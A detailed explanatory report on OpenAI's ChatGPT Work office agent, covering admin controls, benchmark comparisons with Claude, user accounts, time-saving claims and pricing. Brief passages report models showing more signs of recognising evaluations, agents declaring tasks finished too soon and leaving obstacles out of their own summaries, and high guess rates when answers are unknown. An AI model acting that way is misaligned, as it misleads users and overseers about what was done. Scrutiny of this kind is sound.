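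The list of unresolved items from OpenAI's sample finance request may help, but the agent writes that list and may leave out the obstacle it overlooked. The manager can check more directly by asking which file supplied the October figures and opening it herself.

Models may also behave better in simulated offices than in real ones if they recognise that they are being tested. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Such recognition would not explain the omissions, which got worse even under test conditions.

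### What employers can control

A company's administrators can decide which employees get the agent by assigning Work Cloud and Work Local through workspace roles. Separate settings control browser use and network access. In eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, OpenAI turns Work on by default for members with the standard role, so a company that wants to introduce it gradually has to change the setting.

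Codex has a separate permission from Work, so an administrator who wants to keep agents away from files on employees' computers has to switch off both Work Local and Codex Local. If only Work Local is off, employees can still use Codex on those files.

OpenAI's Compliance API lets a company review Work conversations and actions in bulk after they happen. A security team could use it to find out which tasks had accessed a confidential folder. This would help them investigate a leak, but the data might already have left the company by then. To prevent leaks, companies have to rely on limits on apps, websites and actions.

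Companies also need to know how long OpenAI keeps their data. In September, OpenAI offered zero data retention, meaning it does not store the customer's content, to eligible customers who use its models through the API on supported services and have its approval. A company may have this arrangement for its own software, but it may not cover employees using ChatGPT Work. Even when a task runs locally, OpenAI may still store its messages and context in the cloud.

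In the United States, hospitals and other healthcare organisations generally need a contract called a business associate agreement before an outside company can handle patients' health information for them. OpenAI's agreement for ChatGPT for Healthcare does not cover event-triggered tasks, and OpenAI tells customers not to use these tasks to send, store or process protected health information.

Administrators of Healthcare, Enterprise and Edu workspaces have to enable event-triggered tasks before anyone can create them. A clinic would need to be careful about enabling them, because an employee could set up a task that summarises every new email, and it would break OpenAI's rule as soon as a patient wrote in about test results.

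## How well does it do office work?

ChatGPT Work can turn messy material into a presentable report or slide deck, but test results and users' accounts suggest that it often misses something the job required. Most published tests cover only the model. Fewer pair it with OpenAI's harness, and evidence about ChatGPT Work itself comes mainly from individual users, OpenAI and OpenAI's customers.

### GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5

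When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it published scores for Sol, the largest of the three models, and for competitors including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The table shows the tests closest to office work. All the scores are from July except Fable 5's BrowseComp score, which is from OpenAI's September results.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional jobs from 55 fields | 52.7% | 40.5% |
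| GDPval-AA v2 | Pieces of work from 44 occupations | 1,748 points | 1,760 points |
| AutomationBench | Workflows that run across several business apps | 18.1% | 17.4% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 30.7% | 29.8% |
| Toolathlon | Jobs that need many software tools | 58.0% | 61.7% |
| BrowseComp | Searches for hard-to-find facts on the web | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks in ordinary desktop programs | 62.6% | Not reported |

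Sol had a clear lead only on Agents' Last Exam, and that lead shrank. In the text of its July page, OpenAI put Sol at 53.6%, 13.1 points ahead of Fable 5, though the table on the same page gives Sol a slightly lower score. In September OpenAI again listed Sol at 53.6% but put Fable 5 at 48.7%, a lead of about 5 points for Sol.

GDPval-AA is an independent version of GDPval, a test that OpenAI created from tasks that take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Artificial Analysis, which runs GDPval-AA, gives each model a web browser and a computer on which to run commands. A grader then compares two models' work on the same task without knowing which model produced which. These comparisons are used to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5's 12-point lead means that graders would prefer its work about 52% of the time, so the two models were practically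 level.

This rating compares models only with each other, so a model could get a high rating and still produce work that a manager would reject. OpenAI's original GDPval is more informative about whether the work is acceptable because it compares the model's work with a human expert's.

The low scores on AutomationBench and GDP.pdf also matter when interpreting the near-ties. In OpenAI's figures, neither model reached a third of the available score on either test. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of AutomationBench, which gives credit for each objective the model completes without breaking one of the task's rules. GDP.pdf has detailed criteria for each document.

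On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI compared Sol with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 54.8%. An earlier version of the test had 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, including work with files and spreadsheets, according to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5*. Work users depend on the agent's ability to operate a desktop only when it has to click through a program that has no plugin.

OpenAI usually reports the best score a model achieves at any effort setting, so someone using Work at a lower setting may get worse results than those in the table. OpenAI also cautions that it runs these tests in a research environment or through its API, where the instructions and tools can differ from those in ChatGPT.

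### A test with thousands of emails

AA-Briefcase, also from Artificial Analysis, is closer to the job of a manager who has to explain a budget. It has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey helped write them. The AI has to produce work such as financial models and board presentations from nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the files contradict each other.

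Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes three grades. The first comes from pass-or-fail checks on whether the model followed its instructions, found requirements buried in the files and reached the right conclusions. For the other two, graders compare pairs of submissions, once on the quality of the analysis and once on presentation.

GPT-5.6 Sol came second to Fable 5 overall but beat it on one of three grades. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), Sol produced the most attractive documents of any model tested, but it passed only 42% of the checks, compared with 56% for Fable 5. Sol also scored lower for analysis, with 1,592 points to Fable 5's 1,764. If those points follow the usual Elo scale, graders would prefer Fable 5's analysis about 73% of the time.

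Artificial Analysis had worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5.6 before its release, but its findings here were less favorable than the results OpenAI selected. They also give readers reason not to judge a report by its appearance. A model could write a neat two-page explanation of September's overspending without ever having found the message about the delayed product launch.

Fable 5 was also far from reliable. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in June, Fable 5 led on the pass-or-fail checks but passed all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half the checks. A report that misses one requirement can still save someone an afternoon of work, but a person would nearly always have had something to correct in Fable 5's work.

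In June, the stronger models passed about 55% of the checks they could meet from the instructions alone, but about 40% of those that required five or more files. The manager's September report needs one spreadsheet and one Slack channel, so it should be easier than most of these tasks. A report on 20 departments would be more like them.

Artificial Analysis also found that weaker models tended to miss files or deliver nothing usable, while stronger ones more often left out part of what the task required. These omissions take longer to find because the reviewer has to read a finished document.

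### How the newer models compare

GPT-6 Astra, which Work got in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests of operating business apps and desktop programs. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1% for Sol and 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. On a revised version of OSWorld 2.0 that gives credit for partly finished tasks, OpenAI estimated that Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for Sol.

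Independent testers were less impressed overall. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the model level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points behind Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, an average of many tests. Both findings can be right, because the index covers much more than office work. Knowledge work tests make up a quarter of the score in the version Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, and coding, science and general knowledge make up the rest.

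OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, out of its launch material for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called this odd, since OpenAI was presenting Astra as the start of an era in which AI outperforms people at most such work. The omission removed the most direct comparison with human professionals, though it isn't evidence of a bad score.

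At the end of September, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4 points higher than its predecessor on AA-Briefcase and 5 points higher on GDPval-AA, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

Work has offered GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans since 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI advertised them as "a new standard for professional work" and again used Agents' Last Exam as its main evidence. The new Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Anthropic's latest model, Claude Fable 5.2. According to OpenAI, Fable 5.2's result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model, so its score and the new Astra's may not cover exactly the same tasks (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol,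 Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*).

AA-Briefcase ranks the models differently. In early December, the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* had no OpenAI model in its top 15. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,811 points, and Claude Opus 5 was fifteenth with 1,653. Meta, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot all had models on the list. Artificial Analysis had presumably tested GPT-6.2 Astra, because the model already had a score on the Intelligence Index, which includes AA-Briefcase. Astra therefore probably scored below 1,653.

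GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Fable 5.2 on both the Intelligence Index and factual knowledge, but it often guessed when it lacked the right answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for Astra and 55% for Sol. These are percentages of the questions each model couldn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. They support the advice to ask for a source for every figure, particularly when the agent may not have all the files it needs.

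In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of 206 very hard tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, the highest of any model, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some of the tasks. GDPx is a better test of specialists' work than of tasks like a monthly budget report, but the scores show that even the best models still do poorly on experts' hardest jobs.

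OpenAI's models lead on some tests of professional work and trail on others. Anthropic has led on AA-Briefcase from June to December, through several generations of models, so the evidence favors Anthropic for jobs that involve sorting through a company's messy files. OpenAI had the advantage in jobs that consist mostly of operating business apps when it released GPT-6 Astra.

### Tests that include the harness

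A good model can fail in a bad harness, for example if the harness loses the record of what the agent has done. Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index is a useful independent check because it tests each company's model in that company's own coding agent. ChatGPT Work uses Codex's harness and Cowork uses Claude Code's, so the index covers the technology behind both products, though only on programming tasks.

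In July, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 80 on an Artificial Analysis index, and Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 77.2. By September, Artificial Analysis had revised the index, and Fable 5 led Sol by 67.2 to 65.1. A lead this small evidently depends on the choice of tasks. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra matched its predecessor, while GPT-6.2 Sol lost 3 points, mainly because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers, which would also matter in a budget report.

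Comparisons of the two office products themselves are harder to find. One of the more detailed comes from Composio, which makes software that connects agents to business apps. *ChatGPT Work vs Claude Cowork* (Okolo, 2026), published in July, describes 47 test scenarios in programs such as Salesforce, Gmail and Google Sheets. Each agent attempted every scenario once. Before each run, the testers planted records in the app, including near-duplicates and records the agent was supposed to leave alone. Afterwards, a checker compared the agent's answer and any changes to the records with the expected result.

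Fable 5 passed all 47 scenarios and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 45. Sol was about 6% faster on average. It failed these two:

- Sol had to find customer support tickets that had missed their deadline in Zendesk. The right answer was 3, but Sol reported 95 of the 97 tickets it inspected, because it included tickets that the testers had not planted.
- In PostHog, which tracks how people use a website or app, Sol correctly counted 231 people in a group but reported that 186 had an email address. The correct number was 181.

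The second mistake is more worrying for an office user because 186 would not look odd, whereas a manager who expected a handful of late tickets would question an answer of 95. The first mistake may not have been entirely the model's fault. Okolo does not give the wording of the request, so it is hard to tell whether Sol ignored a clear limit or counted tickets that really were late.

The article is also inconsistent about which products Composio tested. Its introduction says the test compares Claude Cowork with ChatGPT Work, but its results table lists Claude Code and Codex CLI, the version of Codex that programmers use by typing commands. If the table is right, Composio tested neither office product. Both agents also reached the apps through Composio's software instead of the products' own plugins.

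Even with the right products, two failures would be too few to show that one agent is more reliable. The agents had the same result on 45 scenarios, so only the other two help to separate them. If the agents were equally good, there would be a 50% chance of both scenarios favouring the same agent (p = 0.5 in an exact McNemar test). The conventional threshold is p < 0.05, which would take at least six disagreements, all favouring the same agent (p of about 0.03). Composio found two disagreements in 47 scenarios, so at that rate six would require roughly 140 scenarios.

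A perfect score on 47 scenarios doesn't show that Fable 5 never fails, either. An agent that failed 6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

The test also covered only short jobs. The agents took about 80 seconds on average, whereas OpenAI promotes Work for projects that last hours. Composio's results do suggest that both agents can usually handle a short, exact task in a familiar app.

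### What users have found

Users report both impressive results and basic failures. Work took Willison's pelican project from research to a finished website, but the site's list of 28 locations does not show how many pelicans it missed. Shlok traced Work's failures with Amazon and Google Photos to the cloud browser, so a better model would probably not have helped.

At launch, Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, said Sol was the first model he had trusted with whole loops of knowledge work, according to The AI Daily Brief's *ChatGPT Just Became A Work Agent* (2026). In the newsletter's summary of early opinion, people handed Fable 5 a large job and left, while Sol was fast enough for them to stay involved. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work, didn't understand what he gained or lost by choosing Work over Codex.

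Okolo also recorded her impressions separately from the 47 scenarios. She preferred Sol's direct manner but trusted Fable 5 more for analysing data. Cowork showed more of its plan and was easier to steer during a task, while Work had a simpler interface and was better for publishing a finished website. She found Work's tools for changing Microsoft 365 files less developed than Claude's, which could matter to a company that works mostly in Word and Excel. Overall, she chose ChatGPT Work for most people, even though Claude had won her test. That choice is reasonable for people who can check the output and care about the other features.

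The November models got worse reviews than their scores would suggest. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks declared finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledged that the experience could still get better. Kan and colleagues, who had just ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, also found OpenAI's new models "extremely unpleasant to work with".

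Stopping too soon is a serious fault in an agent that people leave unsupervised. Ars Technica made a similar complaint about OpenAI's earlier browser agent, and OpenAI said in July that it had solved the problem. Users can easily restart an agent that admits it stopped halfway, but if it presents the work as complete, they have to find what is missing.

These accounts are most useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong. They can't show how often, because people choose their own tasks and are more likely to write about a striking success or failure than an ordinary result. Many of the testers are also AI experts. The manager may word her requests less skilfully than Willison does, though she knows her budget far better than he would.

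### Claims of time saved

OpenAI and its customers say the product saves a lot of time. At launch, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Work had cut the company's month-end close and forecasting "from days to hours". The agent helped the finance team find data, move it into a spreadsheet, reconcile it, make slides and verify the results.

Those are all steps a computer can plausibly speed up, so the claim may well be true. But OpenAI did not publish how it measured the time, how many months it compared or whether the hours include the time people spent checking the work. It had no comparison group, such as a similar finance team that closed the same month without the agent. It is also unclear whether the starting figure of "days" dates from before or after April, when OpenAI's accountants built a workspace agent for parts of the close.

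OpenAI's sales example has a similar problem. OpenAI said Work turned a conversation with a customer into a tailored demonstration within 24 hours, a process that normally takes weeks. The agent organised the notes, sent the request to a specialist and then worked with the technical team. Some of those weeks would normally be spent waiting for colleagues to respond. A team could have shortened that wait without an agent by giving one important customer priority, so a single case doesn't establish how much time the agent saved.

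Zapier's marketing head said Work found "seven figures in potential sales" in leads that nobody had followed up. The revenue from them will depend on how many of those potential customers still want to buy.

Virgin Atlantic gave a more specific account on OpenAI's product page. Nathan Bolt, its head of digital products, said the airline used Work to review competitors' customer journeys and produce a dataset showing where Virgin was ahead or behind. He said an analysis that would normally take weeks now takes hours, but also that Virgin could never do this kind of comparison before. It is therefore unclear what used to take weeks, and whether the new analysis is more thorough or just faster. OpenAI's page doesn't include the dataset or an estimate of its errors.

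OpenAI chose these stories to promote the product, and companies that tried it and gave up would not appear on the page. The stories are good evidence that some teams value the agent and fairly good evidence of which jobs suit it, but poor evidence of how much it saves.

### What a convincing test would measure

A convincing test would count the time people spend as well as the agent's. Suppose a report takes H minutes by hand. With the agent, the user spends R minutes writing the request and answering questions, and C minutes checking the result. If a share q of reports needs fixing and each repair takes F minutes, the average saving is:

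H − (R + C + qF)

The agent's running time doesn't appear in the formula because the user can do something else while it works.

As an invented example, suppose the manager needs 180 minutes to write her September report by hand. With the agent, she spends 15 minutes writing the request and 40 checking the draft, and three reports in ten need another 60 minutes of repair. That averages 15 + 40 + 18 = 73 minutes, so she saves 107. But if she has to trace every explanation back to the original messages, checking might take 120 minutes. If half the reports then need 90 minutes of repair, the average is 15 + 120 + 45 = 180 minutes and she saves nothing. In both cases, the agent could have produced its draft in the same ten minutes, and OpenAI could have described the change as "from hours to minutes".

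She could also save time by checking less. Graders would therefore need to score the reports that people submit, after their corrections, without knowing which ones involved an agent. They should count serious errors separately from small ones, because a wrong total matters more than an ugly chart.

To help with the missing comparison group, researchers could randomly assign a few hundred real tasks from finance, marketing and other teams to employees working with ChatGPT Work, with Claude Cowork or without an agent. If employees chose which tasks to give the agent, they would probably pick the ones that suit it best. Each agent should also attempt the same task several times, since it may succeed once and fail on the next run.

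Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* takes a smaller step in this direction. A researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave the best agents available three tasks that people there had done. He chose tasks that demand long planning, creativity and taste because he thinks existing benchmarks all seem to run into the same bottlenecks. A company could easily copy this approach and learn a good deal by using last month's reports, since it already has the finished versions to compare against.

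The researchers would have to record which model and effort setting they used, and whether each task ran in Work Cloud or Work Local. OpenAI has changed the model in Work so often that the agent could change during a three-month study. The researchers could keep some tasks secret and rerun them after each update to check whether a new model had improved the work or only the benchmark scores.

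## What does it cost, and is it cheaper than Claude Cowork?

ChatGPT Work comes with a ChatGPT plan and has no separate price. The plan includes a certain amount of agent work, and many subscribers can buy more. OpenAI officials told Reuters at launch that the new products would be cheaper and more widely available than rivals'. They were more widely available, but the price comparison is less simple because the main ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost the same and covered different things.

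### Plans in July 2026

Okolo listed the individual plans on 20 July:

| Monthly price | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Free: limited Work in the desktop app | Free: no Cowork |
| $8 | Go: Work for light use | No plan |
| $20 | Plus: Work with Sol, Terra and Luna | Pro: Cowork, with Fable 5 at extra cost |
| $100 | Pro: 5 times the Work and Codex usage of Plus | Max: 5 times Pro's capacity per session, with up to half the weekly limit for Fable 5 |
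| $200 | Pro: 20 times Plus | Max: 20 times Pro's capacity per session, with the same rule for Fable 5 |

The companies' own pages support the main figures. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed the same ChatGPT prices in May, and Anthropic lists Max at $100. Claude Pro was also available for $200 a year, or about $17 a month.

The multiples in the table don't help in choosing between the two companies, because five times Plus and five times Claude Pro are different amounts, and neither company says how many office tasks its basic allowance covers.

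The clearest difference was between the $20-a-month plans. ChatGPT Plus included Sol. Claude Pro subscribers could use Fable 5 within their weekly limits until 19 July, but after that they had to pay for it with usage credits, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*. Anthropic softened the change with a one-time $100 credit.

Anthropic originally planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions. Willison (2026) argued in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from Sol made this untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model.

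### Could people use Work for free?

In its launch post, OpenAI said Work was available in the desktop app on every plan, including Free. But on 30 August, Willison wrote that both Work Cloud and Work Local were only available to subscribers paying at least $20 a month. In November, OpenAI's product page again listed Work as available on all plans, on Mac and Windows.

Willison was probably right about Work Cloud but wrong about Work Local. OpenAI had excluded Free and Go users from the web and phone versions from the start. But its release notes for 16 July list the updated desktop app, which lets users choose between Chat and Work, as available on all plans, and they don't mention any later withdrawal. On 30 July, OpenAI said that Free and Go users could use Terra in Work. Willison's article was almost entirely about the cloud version, so he may not have tested the desktop app with a free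 account. Some accounts may also have temporarily lacked access, because OpenAI updates cloud and local access separately.

OpenAI's claim of wider availability was true in July. Cowork required a paid plan, while free ChatGPT users got a limited amount of work on one computer. That is enough to try the agent but perhaps not to rely on it.

### What uses up the allowance

Work shares a usage allowance with Codex, and with ChatGPT's tools for Word, Excel and PowerPoint on plans that include them, so using any of these leaves less for Work. Ordinary Chat has separate limits.

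OpenAI limits usage per five-hour period and per week on most individual plans. A task uses more of the allowance if it runs longer, reads more material, calls more tools or uses a larger model. A higher reasoning level can also increase usage. Auto-review's safety checks are free.

OpenAI's usage estimates are too broad for careful planning. In May, Plus covered an estimated 15 to 80 messages to GPT-5.5 in Codex every five hours. Those figures were for coding, and OpenAI warns that usage in Work will vary by task.

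If a user reaches the limit partway through a job, Codex can finish the current turn, subject to fair-use limits, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. Work follows the same usage structure, so the same rule presumably applies to an overnight report. Once the turn ends, the user can wait for the limit to reset, upgrade or, on Plus and Pro, buy credits.

OpenAI calculates the credits for a task like this:

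Credits = (new input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

Rates are in credits per million tokens and vary by model. Output costs more than input, and cached input costs much less. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* says that credits expire after 12 months and are normally non-refundable, so buying a large supply for one busy month could be wasteful.

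### One task at API prices

OpenAI also publishes the API prices that developers pay to use the models in their own software. Readers can use these prices to compare what the models cost on one task.

Take the earlier example of a job with 100 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to the prompt. The model reads 100,000 new tokens and rereads about 4.95 million cached ones. Suppose it also writes 20,000 tokens. At the July prices for Sol, the job costs:

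(0.1 × $5) + (4.95 × $0.50) + (0.02 × $30) = $3.58

Without caching, it would cost $25.85. The table uses prices from *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, and leaves out any charge for storing text in the cache.

| Model | New input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | The task in July | The task from 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $3.58 | $2.78 |
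| Terra | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15.00 | $1.79 | $1.43 |
| Luna | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 | $0.72 | $0.14 |

The last column reflects two rounds of price cuts. On 30 July OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. On 21 August it cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by a third, in a promotion due to last until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

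OpenAI attributed the July cuts to greater efficiency. Sol had rewritten some of the low-level code that runs the models, which helped reduce the cost of serving Sol by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also pointed to competition. Companies often wait months before cutting a model's price, but OpenAI waited only three weeks, and cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic.

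Claude Fable 5 used about 24% more tokens than Sol in Composio's test. If it did the same on this task, the cost would be about $4.42 at Sol's July prices. The actual cost would presumably be higher, since Okolo calls Fable the more expensive model.

OpenAI claimed a much larger gap for Luna. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) says that Luna outperformed Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower, which would make Fable 5 almost a hundred times as expensive. But OpenAI published this on the day it cut Luna's price by 80%, and at the launch price Fable 5 would have been closer to twenty times as expensive. OpenAI later raised Fable 5's score on that test, so Luna's lead in score may have shrunk or disappeared.

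These differences matter a great deal to a company running thousands of tasks, but less to the manager with one budget report. If her time costs $60 an hour, four extra minutes of checking cost more than the whole job on Sol. A more expensive model would be worth it if it reliably saved her that time.

### Is the smallest model good enough?

Max Weinbach, an analyst at the consulting firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters at launch that the smallest GPT-5.6 model could complete a task about as well as the largest at one-fifth the cost. He said it was the first time he had seen small models complete "these kinds of tasks".

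Willison quoted OpenAI's launch prices, and Luna's were exactly a fifth of Sol's for both input and output. Weinbach's cost figure was therefore right at launch if the two models use the same number of tokens. By late August it understated the saving, because Luna cost about a nineteenth as much as Sol in the example above.

The claim about quality is less certain, because Reuters did not describe the task or how Weinbach judged the results. OpenAI's claim that Luna beat a much larger competitor on the long professional jobs in Agents' Last Exam gives him some support. But Luna did clearly worse than Sol in OpenAI's test of whether models overwrite a user's changes, so it can match Sol only on some tasks.

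OpenAI recommends using the models together. In its coding example, Sol resolves the uncertain points and makes a plan, then Luna carries out well-specified changes. The manager could use Sol to find out why contractors went over budget and Luna to put the finished explanation into the company's template. If Luna did this badly and the manager noticed, she would lose only a few cents.

### Why API prices don't show what a subscription covers

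At July's API prices, $20 would pay for about five runs of the example task on Sol or 27 on Luna. A Plus subscription might cover more or fewer runs, because its allowance is not simply $20 of API use.

OpenAI's price changes show that it counts included usage and purchased credits separately. When it cut the prices of Luna and Terra, it also made them use less of the allowance in paid subscriptions, but Sol's price cut applied to purchased credits and left included usage unchanged. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* says that Fast mode uses the included allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate and purchased credits at twice the standard rate.

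The timing of the work also matters. A manager who needs ten reports on the last day of the month may hit the five-hour limit even if she barely used the agent in the previous three weeks. With purchased credits, she would pay the same whenever she ran the reports.

Okolo advises running one representative task and recording how much of the allowance it uses. This became easier on 7 August, when OpenAI began showing remaining Work usage in the sidebar for eligible users of personal and Business plans. If the September report uses 4% of the weekly allowance, the manager can expect about 25 similar reports a week, as long as she spreads them out.

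Okolo also complained about the limits. She found that Fable 5 used up its allowance faster but that GPT-5.6 wasn't generous either, and she considered the $100 plans the minimum for "any meaningful work". She had tested both agents at their highest settings, which would drain any plan quickly. In *Introducing New $100/month Pro Tier*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from before ChatGPT Work came out, a user objected to Codex's limits after barely an hour and a half of coding. Neither account shows how often an ordinary office worker would reach the limits.

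### Prices in December 2026

Plus still cost $20 at last report, but the more expensive plans had changed. On 29 September OpenAI introduced a $500 Pro plan and reopened the $200 plan to new subscribers. It also told some people on the $200 plan that their allowance would shrink. A month later it cancelled that reduction and doubled the Work and Codex allowance on the $100 and $500 plans. OpenAI gave no reason in its release notes, but unhappy subscribers and competition are both likely explanations.

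Plus got no such increase. It includes only limited use of GPT-6 Astra, with optional credits after that, while subscribers to the $100 and $200 plans can use their full allowance on that model.

Anthropic had a similar arrangement. Its Max plan still cost $100, and it had added a larger plan called Ultra. Max and Ultra subscribers could use Fable models for up to half of their weekly limits, after which they paid with usage credits. Notebookcheck's *Claude Fable 5.1 is not included in your Pro subscription* reported that Pro subscribers had to pay extra for Fable 5.1 from the start. At $20, OpenAI included some use of its most capable kind of model, while Anthropic charged separately for its own.

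Newer OpenAI models had also made the same amount of work cheaper. OpenAI's credit rates for GPT-5.6 match its reduced API prices if one credit is worth 4 cents. Using that value, the 100-step task would cost:

| Model | Credits | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 89.5 | $3.58 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 22.4 | $0.90 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.7 | $0.07 |

GPT-6.2 Sol would therefore do the job for about a quarter of what GPT-5.6 Sol cost in July, if it used the same number of tokens. Part of the saving comes from caching, because OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input rate for cached text with the GPT-6.2 models, compared with a tenth for GPT-5.6. This helps most on long tasks.

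### How companies limit their spending

OpenAI offers ChatGPT Business to teams of 2 to 200 people. A standard seat costs $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing. A premium seat costs $125, or $100 with annual billing, and has no five-hour limit. Employees who use up their included allowance can draw on credits that the company has bought for everyone.

Large organisations need firmer spending controls because Enterprise and Edu customers on credit-based pricing have no fixed usage limits, so their bills can keep rising as the agent works. OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at roughly $100 to $200 per developer per month, or $20,000 to $40,000 a month for 200 developers. Office workers may use much less, but the cost of a task scheduled to run every hour could add up unnoticed.

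Administrators can set a default limit for the whole company, different limits for particular groups and exceptions for individuals. OpenAI introduced monthly credit limits to replace weekly ones on 18 June, three weeks before ChatGPT Work, according to its release notes (2026). Employees who need more can request it by describing the project and their reason. Those in eligible workspaces can also check their monthly limit and past usage in the desktop app, as OpenAI's *Reviewing Work and Codex usage and using Personal Analytics in ChatGPT Desktop* explains.

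People on personal plans have a weaker safeguard. They can set a monthly maximum on automatic credit purchases, but it doesn't cover credits they buy manually. Running several tasks at once can also push the balance below zero, and part of the next purchase then goes towards the debt.

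## Who uses it, and has it changed the competition with Anthropic?

By late September 2026, ChatGPT Work and Codex had a combined total of more than 35 million weekly users, according to OpenAI, which didn't give separate figures. In the best independent data on American businesses, more companies were still paying Anthropic than OpenAI in October, although OpenAI's sales were growing slightly faster.

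### From 10 million users to 35 million

On 21 July, twelve days after the launch, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Work and Codex had reached 10 million users. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that this was OpenAI's own estimate of weekly users, not a count of paying customers or business seats.

| Date in 2026 | Active users | Products counted |
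|---|---|---|
| Late February | 1.6 million | Codex |
| 2 June | More than 5 million | Codex |
| 16 July | 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 29 September | More than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The combined figure makes it impossible to tell how many people use Work. Even if all 5 million Codex users from June were still active in July, the other 5 million could have come for either product, and any of the original users might have tried Work too. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 complained about this at the time in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), adding that OpenAI had not explained what a person had to do to count as active.

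OpenAI was also giving away a lot of usage. When the count reached 6 million, it reset everyone's allowance and temporarily removed the five-hour limits on Plus, Pro and Business. At 7 million it gave users a reset they could save for later, and at 8 million it reset the allowances again. Some of the July growth may therefore have come from people using these free offers.

The strain on OpenAI's servers is better evidence of real demand. Within 48 hours of the launch, traffic was about twice its previous peak, according to 董's article *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI made its models run more efficiently to give each subscriber about 10% more capacity. It also cut the context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, because the larger one had caused unexpected billing problems.

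OpenAI gave the figure of 35 million users for Work and Codex combined at DevDay, its developer conference, on 29 September. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that figure and adds that ChatGPT as a whole had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that 2.5 million businesses used OpenAI's products. Work and Codex together therefore reached about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

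### How many of them pay?

OpenAI reports weekly users of Work and Codex, meaning people who used the product that week. This is different from counting registered users, who have an account, or paying users, who have a subscription or a seat that an employer buys. The weekly counts presumably include people on the Free plan, who can use Work in the desktop app.

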